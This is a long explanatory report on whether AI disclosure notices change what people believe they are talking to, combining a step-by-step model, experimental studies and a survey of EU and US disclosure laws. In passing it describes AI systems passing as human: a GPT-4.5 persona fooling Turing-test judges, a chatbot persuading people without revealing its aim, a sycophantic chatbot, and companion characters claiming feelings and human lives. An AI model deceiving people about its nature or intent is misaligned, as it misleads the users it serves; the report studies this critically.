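# Do AI disclosure notices change what people believe they are talking to?

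## What an AI disclosure notice is and what it has to achieve

An AI disclosure notice is any message telling a person that they are dealing with an AI system. It may be a line above a chat window, a recorded sentence at the start of a phone call, a statement by the chatbot itself, or a mark on a social media account. The need for such notices has grown because AI output has become harder to recognize. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reviews evidence that people can no longer identify AI text or speech by its quality alone. Laws in the European Union and California now require many AI systems to identify themselves, but a company can comply with such a law without correcting someone's mistaken belief that they are talking to a human.

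An AI receptionist called Emma now answers the phone at doctors' surgeries in Britain for nearly one million patients, according to NDTV's *Meet EMMA*. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by a local patients' body, describes how such calls go in South Yorkshire. The system picks up at once, asks why the caller is ringing, takes a name, date of birth and address, and sends the surgery a written request. A member of staff reads it and decides what happens next.

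Suppose a caller thinks Emma is a new receptionist, because the name is a woman's and a person did the job until recently. To correct her, a notice has to reach her on the phone. She has to take it in while thinking about her symptoms, understand that it refers to the voice she is talking to, and believe it. She also has to remember it later in the call, when she decides how much to explain and whether to ask for a person.

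### Three kinds of disclosure

The surgery could tell her with an interface notice, a disclosure that the product shows or plays around the conversation. Gausen and colleagues give the examples of an "AI Assistant" tag in a chat window and a recorded opening such as "You are speaking with an automated system". The business that runs the service usually controls these notices and can leave them out. A phone call has no screen for a tag, so the surgery would have to rely on the recording.

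Emma could also tell her directly. In self-identification, the AI system says in its own words that it is an AI, either unprompted or in answer to a question like "Am I speaking with a human or AI?". Gausen and colleagues favour this approach because the disclosure stays with the system wherever a business installs it. If the system identifies itself only when asked, however, a caller who is sure that Emma is a human receptionist has no reason to ask.

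A platform label is a mark that a social media or content platform attaches to an account or post to show that AI runs it or made it. *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a study of disclosure in journalism, lists several in current use: "AI Info" on Meta's services, "AI-generated" on TikTok, and "Altered or synthetic content" on YouTube. The reader is often looking at something made earlier, with nobody to ask about it. The platform has to learn that AI was involved, for instance from the creator or from a watermark in the file.

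### Five steps from notice to belief

In product safety research, *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a model in which a warning goes from a source through a channel to a receiver, who must pay attention to it, understand it, reconcile it with existing attitudes and beliefs, and be motivated to act. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* adapted that model to computer security and added retention, the ability to remember a message when it applies. For an AI disclosure notice to correct someone's belief, it must be shown, noticed, understood, believed, and remembered when it matters.

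A disclosure notice has to be shown to the people it is meant for, and many notices fail because those people never see them. Healthwatch Doncaster wants surgeries to consult patients before installing a phone system, and objects to a waiting-room notice the week before because it "by definition never reaches the people who telephone". Chat software can have the same problem. A developer may put an AI tag in its own app, while a clinic that connects the same AI model to its text line shows no tag.

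A disclosure notice has to be **noticed**, and people's own reports of what they read can be unreliable. *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), a summary of a US Federal Trade Commission workshop, describes a study of a risk disclosure in an allergy medicine advertisement. Eighty percent of participants said they had read at least half of the disclosure, but eye tracking showed that most had not read it. Cranor places messages on a scale from active, which interrupt people and may block them until they respond, to passive, which are easy to ignore. The lock icon in web browsers was passive, and some users had never noticed it. A small grey "AI" tag is also passive. People also stop paying attention to things they see every day.

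A notice has to be **understood**, and a person can read every word of it and still draw the wrong conclusion. *More Human or More AI?* cites research in which readers took an "AI-generated" label on a news headline to mean that no human had contributed. Emma's caller could make a similar mistake if she hears that the system is automated and concludes that a computer will decide whether she is ill. In fact, a GP makes the clinical decisions, but patients told Healthwatch Doncaster that nobody had explained this to them. Wogalter and colleagues cite an international standard that requires 67% of the public to understand a safety symbol and an American one that requires 85%. If a notice only just met the American standard, about one caller in seven would still misunderstand it.

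A notice also has to be believed. The caller may understand the recording but think it is wrong, perhaps left over from the phone menu used before the new receptionist started. Wogalter told the FTC workshop that people may pay less attention to a disclosure that conflicts with what they already believe. That would be a problem for AI notices, because the people who most need them are those who believe they are talking to a human.

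**People have to remember that they are dealing with an AI when it matters.** This takes almost no effort on a three-minute call. It is harder when someone talks to the same chatbot for months, or decides weeks later whether to follow its advice. The timing of a notice also affects how well people remember it. In two experiments presented at the same workshop, people who saw a privacy notice before downloading an app answered questions about the notice less accurately than people who saw it after installation. A caller may forget a recorded notice but remember that the other party is an AI, or remember the notice but forget which voice it described.

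### How much a notice can change

The steps combine into a simple model:

**Δ = H × s × n × u × b × r**

- **Δ** is the rise in the share of people with a correct identity belief, compared with the same situation without a notice. An identity belief is what a person thinks they are talking to: a human, an AI, or a mixture of the two.
- **H** is the headroom, the share of people who would hold a wrong identity belief without a notice.
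- **s** is the share of those people to whom the product shows the notice.
- **n** is the share of those shown the notice who notice it.
- **u** is the share of those who notice it who understand it.
- **b** is the share of those who understand it who believe it.
- **r** is the share of those who believe it who still remember it when it matters.

Each rate is conditional on the previous step, and all five refer to people who would be wrong about what they were talking to without the notice. A rate measured on customers in general may overstate the notice's effect, because customers who already suspect an AI need less convincing.

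HeartBot, a text-message chatbot that teaches women about heart attacks, introduced itself by name and did not mention being an AI. Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human* that 31 of the 92 women who texted with it (34%) answered, four to six weeks later, that they had texted a human. The figure is rough because the small sample gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The survey also offered only "human" or "artificial agent" as answers, although people had written HeartBot's messages in advance and staff monitored the conversations.

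If we still take H as 0.34 and assume that each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The notice then corrects about 20 people in every 100 and leaves 14 still wrong. At 80% per step, it corrects only 11. Each step fails only 20% of the time in that second case, but together the failures lose two thirds of the people the notice was for. These success rates are invented.

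### Measuring the change

Researchers measure Δ with a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets the notice, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck. The control group gets no notice, and its answers show what people would have believed anyway. A manipulation check is a question that tests whether participants took in what the researchers told them.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The control group saw only the chat window. A second group first saw a card, for at least ten seconds, explaining that their conversation partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person", and then a banner throughout the chat. A third group saw the same card with an added intent disclosure, which is a notice of what the AI has been instructed to achieve, in this case to change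 the participant's opinion.

In the manipulation check, 97.8% of the second group recalled the label, but 29.5% of the control group also recalled one, although they had not been shown any. If people who miss a label guess "yes" about as often as that, the true noticing rate in the second group was still around 97%. The same correction would be much larger for a weaker notice, where a recall rate of 60% would imply that only about 43% had noticed it.

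Nearly everyone noticed the label, but it had almost nothing to correct, because between 98% and 99% of participants in every group, including the control group, answered that they had talked with an AI chatbot. Even a perfect notice could have corrected at most about two people in a hundred. Finding no effect in this setting is therefore not evidence that the notice was badly made, and it is a poor guide to the effect of the same words on the phone line of a doctor's surgery.

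### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts the people whose beliefs a notice corrects but ignores any it misleads. If AI systems usually announce themselves and humans do not, the absence of a notice starts to suggest a human, so an unannounced AI becomes easier to mistake for one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes this imbalance for pictures, where the rules call for marks on AI-made images and human-made ones generally have none. Its participants gave no sign that they could reliably tell the two kinds of image apart by looking at the face, so they would have had little chance of noticing a wrong label. Notices can also affect beliefs about things other than who made something. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study in which labels on AI images lowered belief in the false claims those images illustrated, but made participants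 more receptive to false claims that came with human-made pictures.

A fuller formula would subtract (1 − H) × m, where m is the share of people with correct beliefs whom the notice misleads. This term is easy to overlook, but it can outweigh the benefit. With headroom at 2%, a notice that misled 3% of everyone else would mislead more people than it could correct.

People also use other cues to work out what they are talking to, so a service's headroom can change. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that their chatbot's polished, fact-heavy style revealed that it was an AI. Among women who used HeartBot, by contrast, each extra point on a seven-point scale of how human the messages seemed was associated with 2.37 times the odds of believing that a human had sent them. Suzuki and colleagues collected both answers in the same survey, though, so some women may have rated the messages as human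 because they already thought a human had sent them. Even so, a clinic that gives its system a warmer voice or a person's name may raise the headroom without changing its notice.

Cranor offers her framework as something like a checklist and warns that people may skip or repeat steps. For example, a caller who missed the opening recording might grow suspicious when Emma asks her to spell a street name for the third time. She might then ask whether she is talking to a real person, which would take her back to the first step.

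### Belief and behaviour

A caller who learns from the notice that Emma is a machine may carry on exactly as before, because she still needs an appointment and this is how to get one. Another caller may have known all along and hang up because the recording adds yet another delay. If the surgery judged its notice by counting hang-ups, it would overlook the first caller, whose belief changed, and wrongly conclude that the notice had changed the second caller's belief.

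Experiments have found both kinds of gap. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the control group and by 13.1 points among those who saw only the AI label. It rose by 6.3 points among those who also saw the intent disclosure. The chatbot's influence fell by about half, while the share of participants who believed they were talking to an AI stayed at 98–99%. Although the study measured an attitude rather than an action, it still shows that people responded to learning the chatbot's purpose when they already knew it was an AI.

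In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 participants discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any outcome, but the main outcomes did not include whether participants believed they were talking to an AI. A stronger banner, which warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, lowered trust and perceived objectivity by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Participants who saw it still felt about as sure that they were in the right, and were about as willing to repair the relationship, as those who saw no banner. The margins of error on the stronger warnings were wide enough that small effects remain possible.

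## What the laws require and whether companies comply

Laws on AI disclosure mostly regulate what a company shows. They affect s in the formula above, the share of people who get the notice, and some add rules on size, wording or repetition that ought to help people notice it. The laws differ most in when they require disclosure. Depending on the place, a company must disclose its AI when it means to deceive someone, when a customer asks, when a reasonable person would be fooled, or whenever the system talks to people.

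### The American duties

California's BOT Act took effect in July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. It forbids using an automated online account to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the message and so sell them something or influence their vote. An operator avoids liability by disclosing the bot clearly and conspicuously. The Act is narrow. A shop whose chatbot has a woman's name and never mentions AI violates it only if the shop intended to deceive, and a telephone system such as Emma is not covered because it is not an online account.

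Utah passed its law in 2024 and narrowed it in 2025. An ordinary business, such as a shop or airline, that uses generative AI to deal with consumers must disclose it only if a consumer clearly asks whether they are talking to a human or an AI. Licensed professionals must disclose the AI without being asked in high-risk matters such as medical or financial advice. Any business can protect itself from enforcement by disclosing the AI at the start of the conversation and throughout it.

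Some newer laws specifically cover companion chatbots, which are built to sustain an ongoing personal relationship with the user. New York passed its rules in the state budget (*Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*, 2025), and they have applied since November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, though this opening notice is required no more than once a day. They must repeat the notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, generally requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the companion was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, and must remind the user every three hours to take a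 break and that the chatbot is not human.

The two states can therefore treat the same conversation differently. If a thirty-year-old talks to an AI companion for four hours in New York, the operator must show a notice and a reminder. In California, the operator could show neither and argue that no reasonable adult would mistake the character for a person.

| Law | What sets off the duty | What the notice must convey | When | Standard for the notice |
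|---|---|---|---|---|
| California BOT Act (2019) | Intent to mislead someone online about the bot's identity, to make a sale or influence a vote | The account is a bot | No set time | Clear, conspicuous, reasonably designed to inform |
| Utah (2024, amended 2025) | A clear question from a consumer, or a high-risk service in a licensed profession | The consumer is dealing with AI | On request; unprompted in licensed professions | Prominent, in licensed professions |
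| New York companion law (2025) | Any AI companion | The user is not communicating with a human | At the start, then every three hours | Clear and conspicuous |
| California SB 243 (2026) | A companion that would mislead a reasonable person, or a user known to be a minor | The chatbot is artificial and not human | Every three hours for known minors; no set interval for adults | Clear and conspicuous |
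| EU AI Act, Article 50 (August 2026) | An AI system that interacts directly with people, unless its nature is obvious | The person is interacting with an AI system | At the first interaction at the latest | Clear and distinguishable |
| Colorado, under draft rules (2027) | A conversational AI service open to the public, with exemptions | The service is AI | Daily, then every three hours or continuously; also on request | Plain language; an on-screen notice as large as the largest text |

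By September 2026, twelve states had companion chatbot laws, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws already apply in New York, California and Hawaii, and start in 2027 in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. All twelve require providers to disclose clearly and conspicuously that the user is communicating with an AI system. Most cover only bots with humanlike features that keep up a relationship over several conversations, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover bots that simulate human conversation generally. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots for business purposes or other narrow functions, so they often don't cover customer service bots.

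Washington's law also requires providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly presenting itself as human to any user, whereas several other states have that rule only for minors. Without such a ban, a user could see a banner that reads "AI" while the character claims to be a woman in Seattle, and would have to decide which to believe.

New York has since passed a stricter law for children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the law prohibits a dozen kinds of companion behaviour with users under 18, and that the attorney general can sue for damages, the closure of the chatbot and the destruction of data. One prohibited kind is output that suggests the AI is human. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of the bill, the same prohibition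 covers output that deceives children about the companion's lack of sentience. A companion could therefore break the law by telling a child that it feels lonely at night, even if it admits to being an AI.

Less than a month later, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI platforms warn users that their answers might be inaccurate. She criticized the bill's "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach," which she said required notices regardless of context and might conflict with free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). An accuracy warning differs from an identity notice, since a person can know they are talking to an AI and still trust it too much, but her objection could apply to identity notices too.

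### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the state filed draft rules to implement it, and a public hearing is scheduled for 26 October, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*. The draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), contains far more physical detail than the statutes above.

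A persistent on-screen disclaimer would have to stay visible throughout the conversation without scrolling, clicking or hovering. It would have to stand apart from the chat, in type at least as large as any other text on the interface. Products with a screen would have to show this disclaimer to minors. Voice products without a screen would have to play minors a spoken disclaimer, louder than the conversation, at intervals and whenever the child asked whether the product was human.

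Operators would have to show adults a notice at the first interaction of each calendar day. After that, they could either display a persistent disclaimer or repeat the notice at least every three hours. They would also have to answer truthfully when asked. Under the draft's definition, a continuous interaction can include temporary pauses and span several chat threads or chatbot profiles. Without that definition, an operator could restart the three-hour clock every time a user opened a new chat or switched to another character.

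Emma might be exempt from these rules, because the Colorado Department of Law treats a bounded task such as scheduling an appointment as a sign that a service deals with a "narrow and discrete topic" and qualifies for an exemption. But patients who are asked why they are calling will sometimes mention suicidal thoughts, and the draft does not exempt simple scripted chatbots that can hold a conversation about suicide or self-harm. A surgery's phone line could therefore be hard to classify.

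### When AI is "obvious" in Europe

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are interacting with an AI. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A clinic in Dublin that bought Emma ready-made would rely on the manufacturer to build in the notice. If the clinic instead commissioned a phone system and launched it under its own name, it would be the provider. Companies that supply only the underlying AI model have no duty under Article 50(1), but the Commission encourages them to build in disclosure too.

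The details come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), whose content the Commission approved on 20 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. They also cover AI agents, which must disclose whom they act for.

A provider can leave out the notice if it is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are interacting with an AI. This standard comes from EU consumer law, where courts use an imagined average consumer to judge whether an advertisement misleads. The provider has to work out who is likely to use the system, including people outside the intended market, and how much an average member of that audience would know and notice. If children, elderly people or people with disabilities are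 likely users, the provider must expect the audience to know and notice less.

In the formula's terms, a provider that relies on this exception is claiming that its headroom is close to zero. Considering only the average person is a poor way to measure headroom. Most of the women in the HeartBot survey answered correctly, so a test based on the typical user might have found it obvious that HeartBot was a chatbot and left a third of its users misled.

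The European Commission avoids most of this problem by reading the exception very narrowly. The exception should apply only where an average person would have "almost no doubt left" that they are dealing with an AI. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough, because people who know about chatbots may still not recognise one. A human-sounding voice or a profile picture of a person makes the AI less obvious. A provider cannot rely on the exception if the general public can use the system and that public includes vulnerable people to whom it is less clear that the system is an AI.

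The Commission accepts the exception for only a short list of systems: coding assistants available only to professional developers, internal tools for trained staff, diagnostic aids for health professionals, AI that helps people operate home appliances, and computer-controlled characters in single-player games. It rejects the exception for lifelike robot pets, realistic avatars in virtual reality, and helpdesk chatbots whose replies people may take for a human's.

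On this reading, a chatbot that nearly everybody recognises as AI will usually still need a notice if it is open to the public. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's political chatbot would be an example if a company released it in Europe. The rule protects the few people who do not realise they are talking to AI, but it also means everyone else sees a message they do not need. The Commission is aware of this drawback and wants providers to fit notices to the context, partly to prevent "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring messages that appear everywhere.

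### What counts as "clear and distinguishable"

Article 50(5) requires the information to be "clear and distinguishable" and to be given no later than the first interaction. The Commission defines clear information as noticeable, easy to understand and accessible to the person concerned, including people with disabilities. Distinguishable information is easy to tell apart from other information and from its surroundings. A notice fails if people can easily overlook it in normal use, for instance because the provider put it in a manual, under layers of menus or in terms of use that few people read.

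Several common practices are not enough on their own as disclosure. Calling the system an "assistant" is too vague, and a website notice that "services on this website use AI" does not identify which service. "This system uses LLMs" names a technology (large language models, the kind behind most chatbots) without telling people what it means for them. A watermark that only software can detect does not inform the person in the conversation, although Article 50 separately requires such marks on generated content. A distinctive tone on a phone line can support a spoken notice but not replace it.

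Emma's manufacturer would therefore need her to start each call with something like the Commission's example for telephone systems, "This is an AI-powered assistant". It is less clear whether "Hello, I'm Emma, the surgery's virtual assistant" would be enough. A caller who has used such systems would understand it, but another might picture a secretary who works from home. The Commission warns about ambiguous references to an "assistant", so the surgery should probably avoid this wording.

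The Commission expects one prominent notice at the start to be enough in most cases. It thinks periodic reminders will probably be needed in riskier settings, including AI companions, health and financial advice, complaints handling, and long conversations with people in distress. Unlike New York, it sets no interval. New York's three-hour interval seems too long for how people use these products, since a user who talks to a companion for forty minutes every night will never reach the first repeat. The wording of these laws doesn't show whether more frequent reminders would help.

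Under the guidelines, the system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks, or when the conversation gives reason to think the person is confused about it. If a caller asks Emma how long she has worked at the surgery, or says they hope she gets home before the snow, the system should correct the mistake even though the caller never asked whether Emma was human. None of the American duties in the table goes this far. This duty is also much harder to implement than a banner, because the software has to recognise a wrong belief from indirect remarks.

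### Evidence of understanding

None of the laws in the table requires a company to prove that users understood its notice. The American statutes use "clear and conspicuous" or similar words, which describe the notice rather than what users understood from it. The European standard comes closer because it requires a clear notice to be noticeable and easy for its audience to understand. A regulator could reasonably object if a large share of users still thought they were talking to a human. But the Commission does not require a user test or set a minimum share of users who must understand the notice, whereas the standards for safety symbols do both. Even a provider that relies on the "obvious" exception, and so must show that it applies, can argue from the product's audience and design without evidence from users.

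Colorado's draft comes closest to requiring operators to test their disclosures. For screenless voice products used by minors, the operator must repeat the disclaimer often enough to keep users aware that they are interacting with an AI. In judging whether the intervals are reasonable, the Colorado Department of Law would consider whether the operator had tested users' understanding of this and made changes afterwards. When deciding whether a service is designed to encourage emotional dependence, the department would also consider whether the operator tests how well its reminders work. Because testing is only one of several factors in both cases, an operator could comply without doing any, and the draft sets no pass mark for those that do.

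European law also restricts the experiments that would supply this evidence, because they need a control group that gets no notice. The Commission confirms that researchers may withhold the notice when they use a system built solely for scientific research. Its example is a study of whether people can tell a talking AI from a human. But a company with a product on the market must now give every European customer the notice. It can still compare different notices, but it can no longer observe what those customers would believe without one.

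### What is known about compliance

Regulators have had little time to enforce these duties. By early December 2026, Article 50 had applied for four months, and nine of the twelve state laws had not yet taken effect. Companies that violate Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. In Europe, anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can complain to the authorities. Complaints will work less well against undisclosed AI, because a person who thinks the AI was human has no reason to complain.

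Two large cases in the same industry do not settle how good a notice has to be. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million for data protection failings. In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. According to Levy, that suit relies on consumer protection laws, which cover many kinds of deception besides a missing AI notice.

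*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what companies show users. From a list of more than 130 companion apps, the researchers chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script through each app on a factory-reset phone, creating an account and a character, exploring the free features, then paying for a subscription and cancelling it. Two researchers independently annotated the recordings of the free and paid stages, then compared their notes.

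The study found 87 cases in which an app gave unclear, missing, delayed, false or misleading information. Replika had the most, with 26, and HiWaifu and Linky had the fewest, with 14 each. The cases cover all kinds of information, and many concerned prices, subscriptions or exaggerated claims about a character's memory. The main results don't count AI notices separately, so they don't show how many of the 87 cases were failures to disclose AI.

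The apps' designs also undermine any notice they carry. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances of apps presenting their characters as humanlike. Characters proposed going out for coffee or taking a walk together, and many claimed emotions and desires. Paradot's profiles give characters a job and a home city, as on a dating app. Replika keeps a "diary" of what a character did while the user was away. None of this is necessarily an express claim to be human, so Washington's rule might not cover it. New York's ban on output that suggests the AI is human is broader, but it protects only minors.

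Linky lets users chat with each other as well as with AI characters. It also sends large numbers of unsolicited messages, and its notifications do not make clear which come from people and which from AI characters. The researchers sometimes could not tell. Linky's name in the app store includes "AI", so users presumably know that some of the characters are artificial, but they cannot use that to work out whether a particular message came from one.

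A general banner would not fix this. "You are talking to an AI" would be false for some of the conversations, and a user who believed it might send private photographs to a stranger, thinking only software would receive them. For such services, the Commission's guidelines require disclosure for the specific outputs that come from an AI, unless a human has properly reviewed and sent them. Linky would therefore have to mark each AI character, in the notification as well as in the chat.

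The walk-through cannot show how many apps comply with the current rules. Its snapshot dates from November 2025, nine months before Article 50 applied. The researchers found the apps through the Irish and UK app stores, so the American laws probably did not govern what they saw. They caution that their sessions were too short to observe how the apps behave in longer use. They reopened each app after 4 and 25 hours away, but this could not test for a three-hour reminder, which is due only while the user keeps talking. Article 50 also covers customer service bots, but a study of companion apps cannot show how often those bots comply.

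Rauh and colleagues doubt that a single warning is adequate for products designed for long and intimate use, and the Commission's later guidelines reflect a similar view. To check for the reminders, an auditor would need to talk with each app continuously for at least three hours, or at least fifteen hours for these five. The auditor would then have to repeat the test with an account that the operator knew to be a minor's, because California requires the three-hour reminder only for those users.

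## What people believe without a notice, and how much a notice changes it

Headroom, the share of people who would mistake an AI for a human without a notice, has ranged from 2% to more than 70% in studies. It depends on how the AI writes, where the conversation happens, and whether people have any reason to wonder whether it is an AI.

### Texting with HeartBot

The 34% of women who thought HeartBot was human had plenty of clues that it wasn't. Suzuki and colleagues recruited them through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and each woman read about the study's aims and signed a consent form before she received a number to text. The chatbot then introduced itself by a name ending in "Bot". But its messages arrived by SMS, where people are used to hearing from other people, and the conversations were short, averaging 13 minutes and about 82 words typed by each woman. Only 27 of the 92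 asked HeartBot a question, so most did little that might have revealed it was a chatbot.

Experience with chatbots made little difference. Among the women who thought HeartBot was human, 55% had used a chatbot in the month before the study, compared with 59% of those who answered correctly. The two groups were also almost the same age on average.

The 34% is an uncertain measure of how much a notice could change beliefs, because the researchers asked four to six weeks after the conversation. A woman who had recognised the chatbot at the time may have forgotten by then, and a notice at the start of the chat would not necessarily have changed her answer.

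### When people are looking for the AI

In a Turing test, a person questions hidden partners and tries to tell human from machine. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026; results first reported in 2025), Jones and Bergen had students and paid online participants play 1,023 games of up to five minutes. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a human and an AI side by side, then had to choose which was the human.

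Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person in 73% of games when its instructions told it to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. They picked it in only 36% when it was still told to convince them it was human but had no persona. Removing the persona lowered the rate for Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B from 56% to 38%. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of games, sometimes because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

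Judges still mistook models for people when they had more time. When Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and a fixed 15 minutes per game, judges chose the newer GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, both with the persona. Judges who knew more about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate in any of the experiments.

Using Finnish did not clearly help judges either. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finns to do better than Americans at telling the human from the AI, because AI models have less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. In 36 games against ChatGPT 5.2, 17 judges identified the human, 16 mistook the AI for the human and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the true accuracy could be well above or below half.

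The Finnish judges often relied on writing style, and in rounds where they went mainly by language, they were wrong more often than right. Segersven and Henttonen describe a judge who took a missing comma and the Finnish equivalent of "gonna" as signs of a human. Judges did better when they looked for personal memories and feelings, or tested the known weaknesses of AI models. Many people trust style cues, but these are among the easiest to fake, since a developer can add slang with one line of instructions.

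Someone phoning a surgery hears one voice and has no human to compare it with, so tests with a single partner are closer to that situation. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players who had a bot identified it only 60% of the time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports an earlier five-minute test in which people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans to be human only 67% of the time.

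Speech may still be easier to judge than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for voice systems, human judges correctly classified 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine, but only 70% of those between two people. If Emma's callers were as good at recognizing a machine as the judges, about one in six would take her for a human.

The judges in these Turing tests knew that they might be talking to an AI and were trying to catch it, which should make them harder to fool than Emma's callers. That difference makes the tests understate headroom, but they also overstate it because developers don't usually tell a customer service system to pretend to be a person. A 73% result therefore cannot simply go into the formula as H.

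### When nobody has mentioned AI

People seem to suspect AI much less when nothing prompts them to. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or an application for a nanny job. ChatGPT had written all the emails. They told one group that Alex had written the message alone, a second that a chatbot had written all of it, and a third that either could have written it. A fourth group heard nothing about AI, as with most real emails.

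Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence. On a combined scale where zero was about average, Alex scored 0.39 among participants told that Alex wrote without AI and −0.94 among those told that Alex used it. Participants told nothing gave Alex 0.43, which was statistically indistinguishable from the score for human writing. Those told that it could be either gave 0.13.

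Zhu and Molnar used these scores to estimate how likely people thought it was that AI had written the message. If someone's rating under uncertainty is a weighted average of the two ratings they would give under certainty, the weight on AI is:

**p = (uncertain − human) / (AI − human) = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.19**

So even after a reminder that AI might have written the email, people behaved as if the chance were about one in five. By the same calculation, the group that got no reminder behaved as if the chance were roughly zero. Yet 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks, and the participants' average guess was that 42% of Americans had done so at some time. They knew the practice was common but apparently did not apply this to the email in front of them.

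A second experiment seven months later, with 654 people, found the same pattern for text messages, a social media post and a dating profile. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who often sent AI-written messages were no more likely to suspect that others did.

Both experiments used imaginary situations and measured suspicion through ratings of Alex instead of asking directly who had written the message. They also concern a real person who may have used AI, not an AI that talks on its own. A live conversation gives people more clues. Still, the results support the European Commission's view that general awareness of chatbots does not make it obvious when a particular speaker is an AI.

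The table shows the direct measurements. They come from different years and groups of people, so the differences between them are not all due to the setting.

| Setting | What people expected | Share who took the AI for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot in a survey, no notice (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Outreach from a political campaign | At most 2% |
| Spoken dialogues (*Human or Machine?*) | A human or a machine | 16% |
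| HeartBot by text message (Suzuki and colleagues) | A health service called HeartBot | 34% |
| Two-minute text game (*Who are you?*) | A human or a bot | 40% |
| Finnish text game (Segersven and Henttonen) | One human and one AI | 44%, with 8% undecided |
| GPT-4 in a five-minute chat (Jones and Bergen) | A human or an AI | 54% |
| GPT-4.5 with a persona (Jones and Bergen) | One human and one AI | 73% |

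### A direct test of an AI notice

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment with the campaign chatbot from 26 to 31 July 2026, in the week before Article 50 began to apply. They recruited the 1,500 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person rated one of 60 policies, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and then rated the policy again.

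The survey presented the chatbot as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. They chose policies on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in an earlier study, so that there would be a sizeable effect for a notice to reduce. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adapt to it.

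Everyone outside the control group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge. Those who got only the AI notice then saw a banner above and below the messages that read "AI-generated content — you are chatting with an AI chatbot". The card and banner are much more prominent than a small tag in the corner of a screen.

In the control group, 98% said they had talked with an AI chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw the notice. The rest chose "a human" or "not sure". A notice could therefore have corrected about ten people in the control group, while about five of those who saw only the AI notice were still wrong or unsure. With roughly 500 people in each group, a difference of five could easily be due to chance, so the experiment cannot show whether the notice corrected anyone.

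The chatbot did not tell the control group that it was an AI, and a search of the transcripts found no conversation in which it said so without being asked. Its polished style may have revealed that it was an AI, and the setting may have helped. A chat box inside an online survey, with a counter for completed rounds, suggests a chatbot more strongly than a text message from an unknown number does.

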